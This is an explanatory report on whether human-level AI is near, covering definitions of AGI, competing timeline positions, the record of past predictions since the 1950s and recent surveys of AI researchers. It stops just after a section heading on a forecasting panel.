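# Is Human-Level AI Near Enough to Plan For, or a Worry Taken from Science Fiction?

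## What is in dispute, and what the terms mean

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a computer system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, and experts disagree about when they will succeed, with forecasts ranging from next year to several decades from now. A few scholars hold that such systems already exist. Others suspect that the expectation of human-level AI comes more from novels, films and sales talk than from evidence. The dispute matters to governments, firms and individuals because they must decide whether to prepare.

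The disagreement grew sharper in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a report on Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

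Critics answer that records of real work do not support such forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research. He estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings and now objects to what forecasters infer from them. He argues that faster automation of AI research is not evidence that the automation will lead to superintelligence. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report as proprietary. OpenAI published richer data, but found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure.

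### Possible, near, worth planning for

Public debate often conflates three claims: that human-level AI is possible, that it is near, and that people should plan for it now. Each needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

Many people think human-level AI is possible but don't commit to a date. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, a 2025 overview by Hastings-Woodhouse, found that most experts in the industry agree it is possible, though their estimates of when it will arrive range from a few years to decades. A pharmacologist or lawyer who says "I'll believe it when I see it" can also hold this view, since that doubt is about timing.

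Whether to plan for human-level AI depends not only on how near it is, but also on what the system would do and whether anything done today would help. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that human-level AI already exists, but according to R&D World he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. A finance ministry has little to prepare for in a system like that. Someone might also expect a far more capable system soon but think its effects will come slowly enough to deal with as they appear.

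Someone can also favour planning while doubting that human-level AI is close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He still considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case development takes longer.

### The vocabulary

"Strong AI" has two meanings. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Later writers use it for AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, whether or not it has a mind. The later sense is the relevant one for planning, because a machine that could do an accountant's job would put the accountant out of work even if it understood nothing. Searle's question still influences the debate. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio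 (2026) says the claim that human-level AI has arrived comes from functionalism, a theory of mind that he describes as based on how a machine behaves.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the current name for human-level AI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how a small group of researchers adopted the term in the lean years of the 1990s, before business leaders took it over and its meaning became less precise. Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the range of tasks a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

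Official definitions vary as well. OpenAI uses an economic definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject that approach, arguing that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. They define AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

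Superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts in virtually every intellectual field. The US government now uses the term in an unrelated sense. On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", which for now covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covers in existing law. An agency's report may therefore class a spam filter as Super Intelligence, so the new term is not evidence of a system's capability.

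A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is most useful as a set of probabilities over years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level, and it need not be the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to arrival in 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. If 2031 begins without such a system, that hardly refutes the forecast, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance.

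*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and many people read the title as a predicted date. Seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### How the definition moves the date

Two forecasters who agree about every fact concerning machines will still give different dates if they mean different things by AGI.

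One meaning of human-level AI is a system that does most computer-based work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defines it similarly, as a system that can do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. According to R&D World, he considers OpenAI "70 to 80% there" and expects it to reach that point within a couple of years, with abilities still uneven.

A stricter definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date it is met therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level, and merely competent work is not enough. A system that writes superb software but handles a difficult client badly would fail. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that real jobs do not divide neatly into self-contained tasks and that much of the work depends on context that is hard to hand over to an AI, which is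 a reason to expect some occupations to take much longer than others.

A definition that also includes physical work requires robots, which raises questions about hardware, factories, and safety in homes and streets. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from AGI and call it "Replacement AI", a system that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Any machine that met this definition would in effect also meet the two less demanding ones, so it cannot be met before they are and will probably be met a good deal later.

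Forecasters' dates for human-level AI can differ because they define it differently or because they disagree about when it will arrive. The effect of the definition is easier to see in the AI Futures forecasts, where the same people used the same evidence to give odds on two milestones. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. For AI that could automate all white-collar work, their individual estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

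Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace such verbal definitions with a score. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which uses a century of test results to sort human mental abilities into broad groups, and adapted tests for people into tasks for machines. Ten abilities count for 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
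| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in two years, but one row stayed at zero because neither model could keep learning from experience and retain what it learned. The paper concedes that the equal weights are a choice. The total can also mislead, since a system could score 90 points and still have a kind of amnesia because it lacks long-term memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the 2025 systems do not pass, because this definition requires parity across the whole profile. The scores do not cover newer models such as OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026. The scoring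 paper gave no arrival date, but it called a full score unlikely within the following year.

### The main positions

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that current language models are already artificial general intelligence (AGI) by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's write-up for the university, they set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance (olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields) and revolutionary discovery. They say that leading models meet the first two and that few humans meet the third. They argue that a machine doesn't have to be perfect or master everything to qualify, since no individual person does.

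Two replies dispute this. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on tests is weak evidence of flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. They say that AGI originally meant this kind of competence and that Chen's group has redefined the term. Some of their evidence is out of date. They played down the models' mathematics as isolated problems and recombined techniques, but by November Mother Jones was describing frontier models as superhuman at mathematics. Their point about reliability outside tests does not depend on that example. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that next-word prediction, a mechanism we know because we built it, fully explains what language models do, so the explanation does not need to include intelligence. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but his standard would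 be hard for any engineered system to meet. It is also more relevant to Searle's question than to how machines could affect a labour market.

*Within a few years.* Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Brockman and the AI Futures group also expect human-level AI within a few years. Much of the case for these short timelines depends on AI speeding up AI research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimates five to 10 years. He also sets a higher standard: all human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity. He thinks one or two breakthroughs may still be missing.

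*Decades away.* People who hold this view expect the remaining work to be harder than test scores suggest. Their reasons, as collected by Hastings-Woodhouse, are that tests favour skills that are easy to mark and that a feedback loop in AI research may stall for lack of computing power. In a 2023 survey, machine-learning researchers still forecast human-level AI for 2047.

*Not by current methods.* Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the same Davos meeting that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He does think the goal is possible, and has founded a company to pursue it by another method.

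Another view is that AI may become extremely capable but spread slowly, while offices, hospitals and laws change at their usual speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and forecasters of imminent superintelligence expect AI to do so faster. Ravi Kumar, the head of the consultancy Cognizant, told Kahn that most businesses had not yet done the hard work of reorganising around the AI they already have.

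### What the charge of science fiction means

People who dismiss human-level AI as science fiction may mean that the idea began in stories, and there is some truth in that. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, starts from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who built many of his stories around AI that makes itself smarter ever faster and predicted that this would happen between 2005 and 2030. But the mathematician I. J. Good had already envisioned that mechanism, so even here fiction and theory are hard to separate.

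"Sci-fi" may also be shorthand for a lack of evidence. Mother Jones uses it roughly this way when it sums up the critics' data as pointing to a world where AI transforms a great deal but "things don't get so sci-fi so quickly". Only measurements of AI systems and their effects can support or refute that claim.

Another complaint is that stories distort how people picture human-level AI. In the films that Musser recalls, HAL 9000 goes into operation on 12 January 1992 and Skynet becomes "a new order of intelligence" on 29 August 1997. Each is a single machine that arrives on a single day. Someone who expects this may wait for a machine to wake up and overlook a set of systems with uneven abilities that take over one task after another. A person can make this complaint and still believe that human-level AI is close.

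An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true; philosophers call the contrary assumption the genetic fallacy. Storytellers imagined both voyages to the Moon and time machines, and only the voyages came true. Learning where a belief came from can, however, remove a bad reason for holding it. If a minister expects human-level AI by 2030 only because films have made it vivid, learning this should leave the minister without grounds for the belief or for its opposite. Similarly, a chief executive who profits from the forecast deserves less trust on his word alone, but he may still be right.

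## How past predictions of human-level AI turned out

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every forecast that it would arrive by now has been wrong. Sceptics cite those failures as a reason to doubt today's forecasts, though the most famous ones came from a handful of pioneers, and many of their colleagues expected a much longer wait. By contrast, experienced forecasters in 2022 underestimated how fast AI would improve.

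### The pioneers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made two of the best-known predictions. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He expected them to handle the full range of problems open to the human mind within a "visible future". He gave no date for that, but he expected a computer to be world chess champion within 10 years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 40 years after the lecture.

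Simon's more famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most writers cite it from his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The forecast failed whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him and spending the time on legal work. People could likewise keep their jobs even if machines could do all of them, so the passage does not weaken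 Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. It does show that he was not predicting mass unemployment. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that Simon's 1960 predictions about how people and machines would divide work held up remarkably well, unlike his better-known predictions about AI.

I. J. Good, the mathematician who described the intelligence explosion, repeatedly revised his forecasts for advanced AI. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off explosive progress in science in 1978, and in 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take a decade. His targets varied, but each central date was 16 to 24 years away when he gave it.

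The most extravagant prediction of the period may not be genuine. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months at a time, although according to a later historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen.

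Critics of Minsky can cite his own writing instead of the Life quotation. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

It is too early to call Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction a failure, as people often do, because its range of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left.

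Many other researchers expected human-level AI to take longer than these pioneers did. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Most were too optimistic, since the 50 years ended in 2022, but the 42% who said more than 50 years may still be right.

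### The doubters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He claimed that no chess program could play even amateur chess. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) points out that this was true when he wrote it, but progress soon made it false.

His main argument held up better. AI programs of the 1960s mostly manipulated symbols using hand-written rules, and Dreyfus thought this approach could not produce human intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly answered it at the time and often misrepresented it when they did. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed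 with the techniques of the day. That broader claim is harder to defend now, because today's language models run on digital computers and learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similar doubts but expressed them more precisely. At a 1961 panel discussion, he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components work together and no single component has a simple, easily described function. The neural networks behind current AI fit that description fairly well, although they run as software on conventional chips. He also warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent.

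Arguments that machines could *never* do something have a worse record. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. He also appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. Muehlhauser replies that the human brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why a machine could not be.

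In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a pessimistic report on AI research, which the British government relied on to end support at all but two universities. His pessimism about the prospects for general intelligence held up for decades, and researchers themselves were concluding in the 1970s that their methods worked only on carefully simplified problems. The report was a worse guide to funding, because by 1986 a narrow program called R1, which configured computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Britain had restored its funding by then.

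Muehlhauser thinks the commercial AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow products such as R1, though some people count it as a second round of failed promises about human-level AI. A collection of past predictions includes only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another against overpromising. This history does not fit the common story that the field has promised human-level AI in every decade.

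### Counting the predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes. It draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

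Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the named year when a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance. For a survey of many experts, he used the median expert's date. He sometimes had to guess, for example about whether "during this century" meant a range or an end date. The resulting years were often half a century apart, which by itself is evidence that most of the forecasters could not have been right.

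Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for the poor forecasts. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their expected lifetime, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data do not support the idea.

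The second explanation is that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make forecasters' work look important but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their careers. The authors found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The authors concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the old ones.

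The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified, and took "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. As a result, five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what his coding meant.

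Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual field, and Grace published the result.

| Forecaster | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but people who worked specifically on AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. The table doesn't show whether they knew more or whether people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to choose that work.

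*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still reports the original finding that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts, although it had been corrected. The paper's more general advice, to be cautious about putting much probability on any one future, does not depend on that result.

The collection also has a sampling problem that recoding cannot fix. Muehlhauser examined a version of it with 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the search had close ties to those futurists, so a search through the machine-learning community might have produced quite different dates. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* also disputes the usual lesson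 about excessive optimism. It reports that predictions look fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of very early ones.

### When forecasters were too cautious

Researchers surveyed after 2016 tended to predict later dates for human-level AI than those surveyed earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys since 1972 and found that most of the recent group estimates fell between 2040 and 2070, while most earlier ones fell between 2035 and 2050. AI then improved faster than most forecasters expected.

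The clearest evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

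| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to each of many unrelated events should see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single surprise like this could be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation when all four results exceeded expectations. The four errors are not independent, though, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all the results, and someone who underestimated that improvement would have underestimated all four.

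The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

The tournament also does not show that the specialists were better forecasters overall. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, for which such a rule is hard to beat. The rule might do much worse on a question about human-level AI, where the trend may break.

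The results also don't show whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists worried more than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The institute later found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

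### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

If human-level AI has not yet arrived, every forecast that it would arrive by a date now past was wrong. This would be true whether it was two years away or 200, so the failed forecasts are little evidence of how far away it is. Similarly, someone waiting for a bus who announces every minute that it will come in the next minute will be wrong every time except the last. Her failures are little help in working out where the bus is, though they are a good reason to ignore her announcements.

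The poor record of past predictions is a better guide to how confident forecasters should be than to when human-level AI will arrive. Good forecasters usually learn from quick feedback, and Armstrong and Sotala point out that people who predict human-level AI get almost none. They concluded that anyone forecasting its arrival should be much less certain. This applies to sceptics too. Someone who is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2045 and 2055 should move some of that probability to later years, but also some to the next few. Someone who is sure of 2027 should also widen their range, but because hardly any earlier years remain, nearly all of the probability they move has to go to later ones. The historical record therefore counts against a confident forecast of 2027, but much less against one that gives that year a modest chance.

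Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so their errors don't settle whether human-level AI is near. Simon and Minsky expected too much too soon, while the forecasters of 2022 predicted lower test scores than AI systems went on to achieve. Test scores are a limited guide to human-level AI, however, because a system can win a mathematics medal without being able to do most jobs.

The reasons the early forecasts failed give sceptics a better argument. Many pioneers thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Computers mastered chess, but general intelligence did not follow. A 1982 article in Fortune, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this reasoning the "first-step fallacy". People who commit it see a simple program work and conclude that more work along the same lines will produce a machine with useful, general intelligence. Today's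 forecasters may be making the same mistake about mathematics and programming. The comparison is weaker because current systems are far more general than a chess program, but judging whether they are general enough requires studying the systems themselves rather than early forecasts such as Simon's.

The saying that human-level AI is "always twenty years away" was never accurate for the field as a whole. Even in Armstrong and Sotala's data, about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. The saying fits Good's forecasts well, but not the current dispute, in which the AI Futures Project and Demis Hassabis both name dates no more than 10 years away. Most forecasters who name such early dates will still be working when those dates arrive, so they are more likely to see their predictions tested during their careers than forecasters who look 20 years ahead.

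The 2022 tournament will provide another check in 2030. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

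## What researchers and forecasters answer when asked for a date

In the latest large survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives about a 40% chance of human-level AI, under a different definition, by 2050. In a small poll in October 2026, more than a fifth of researchers said human-level AI already existed. These groups answered different questions, and in the large surveys, changing only the wording has moved the date by more than half a century.

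### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation that Katja Grace co-founded, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so this is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

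The first two surveys went to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation widened the pool to six conferences and journals in 2023. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

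| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

The date researchers forecast barely changed in the six years to 2022, then came 12 years closer over the next year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, but AI Impacts also recruited from three times as many venues, and the new respondents may have had different views. The change in recruitment cannot explain the further five-year shift in 2024, because the survey used the same six venues.

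The years in the last column are calculated from all the respondents' answers and are not dates that a typical respondent named. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the question. Some people are given a probability, such as 50%, and say how many years it will take to reach it, while others are given a number of years and state the probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves (1,714 of them in 2023), and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

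The year in which this kind of average reaches 50% can be very sensitive to individual answers. Suppose that two researchers are certain of arrival by 2035 and three are certain that it will come only after 2090. The average stays at 40% from 2035 until after 2090, so the 50% year falls after 2090. If one of the three joins the first two, the 50% year jumps to 2035. Real respondents are much less certain than this, so the real curve is smoother, but it is still fairly flat. The 2023 curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. At that slope, raising the probability for 2042 by only about 10 points would bring the 50% year forward from 2047 to 2042.

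### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. In 2023 the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for "every task".

The two answers are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too. The date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to have machines that are better at everything and then leave them idle for generations. He notes that the researchers who ran the survey were also puzzled.

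*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, offers the explanation that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. This would account for a delay of decades, since businesses adopt new machines slowly. But the question about occupations, like the one about tasks, told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored this instruction, in which case they did not answer the question AI Impacts asked.

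Someone who reads "every task" may imagine a long list of separate exercises, many of which AI can already do, while "every occupation" may bring to mind a head teacher or a midwife, whose work is difficult to break into exercises. If so, the later date given for occupations might be more realistic, because respondents were considering whole jobs. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the gap did not arise because more sceptical people happened to be asked about occupations.

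The gap narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, when the date for all occupations was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the fourth survey still don't know why the gap is so large, though they suspect that the different definitions and question formats contribute.

A newspaper that reports "experts expect human-level AI by 2042" has chosen one of two answers from the same survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analysis by Tom Adamczewski, combined the answers to both questions in the 2023 data and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of a single year, so that readers can see how widely the forecasts are spread.

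The wording of the question affects the 10% dates less than the 50% dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance for "every task" by 2027 and for "all occupations" by 2037. That gap is 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. The survey therefore gives governments a more consistent date for when human-level AI becomes a serious possibility than for when it becomes likely.

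### Who replies

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not take part. If people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to take part, the survey's dates will skew too early.

AI Impacts tries to limit bias in who responds to its surveys. It writes to every author it can find, pays those who reply (Grace mentions $50 each) and keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In that survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. AI Impacts also cites an analysis of 199 other surveys, which suggests that a response rate of about 10% is normal for a mailing list of this size. A similar recent survey of AI researchers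 had a response rate of 4%.

The known biases in the sample probably make the forecast date too late. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than other respondents did. The fourth survey probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts recruits from. If those employees share their chief executives' expectations, including more of them would make the date earlier.

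Nobody knows what the other non-respondents think. Even so, an imperfect survey of 1,580 people is a better guide to opinion in the field than the handful of researchers who appear in the news, a point Grace made to Pillay (2024) in a TIME interview.

### Asking about the method

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Reports often quote this result as a late forecast, though it doesn't give a date. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presents it as a sign of delay, and the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts have superseded the date in that headline.

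The AAAI question was about method, so the answer implies no particular date. Demis Hassabis, who suspects that a breakthrough or two is missing, could agree with the 76% and still expect human-level AI within 10 years. Someone else might think that current methods will be enough but that the necessary chips and power stations will take 30 years to build. AI companies also keep changing their methods, and the 76% will have been right if one of them reaches human level in 2030 with a technique that hardly anyone used in 2025.

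In a more recent poll, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 when AGI would arrive and whether current methods could produce it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Yet 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be.

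Whether someone believes that AGI needs a breakthrough is a poor guide to when they expect it. By these percentages, about 68 of the 103 respondents thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 thought that it needed a breakthrough. The two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. They expect the breakthrough soon or believe that it has already happened.

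The poll is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The 22.3% who said that AGI exists were 23 of the 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, and these respondents selected themselves by choosing to fill in an online questionnaire. Contributing to a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) was enough to qualify.

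Its definition of AGI was also fairly undemanding: a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. A researcher could say that today's models meet that standard and still not expect machines that can do every task until the 2040s. Some respondents may also have read the definitions loosely. Slightly more respondents (26.2%) said that AI can already improve itself recursively with little human involvement, which goes well beyond what METR found at Anthropic in November.

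### A panel that forecasts regularly

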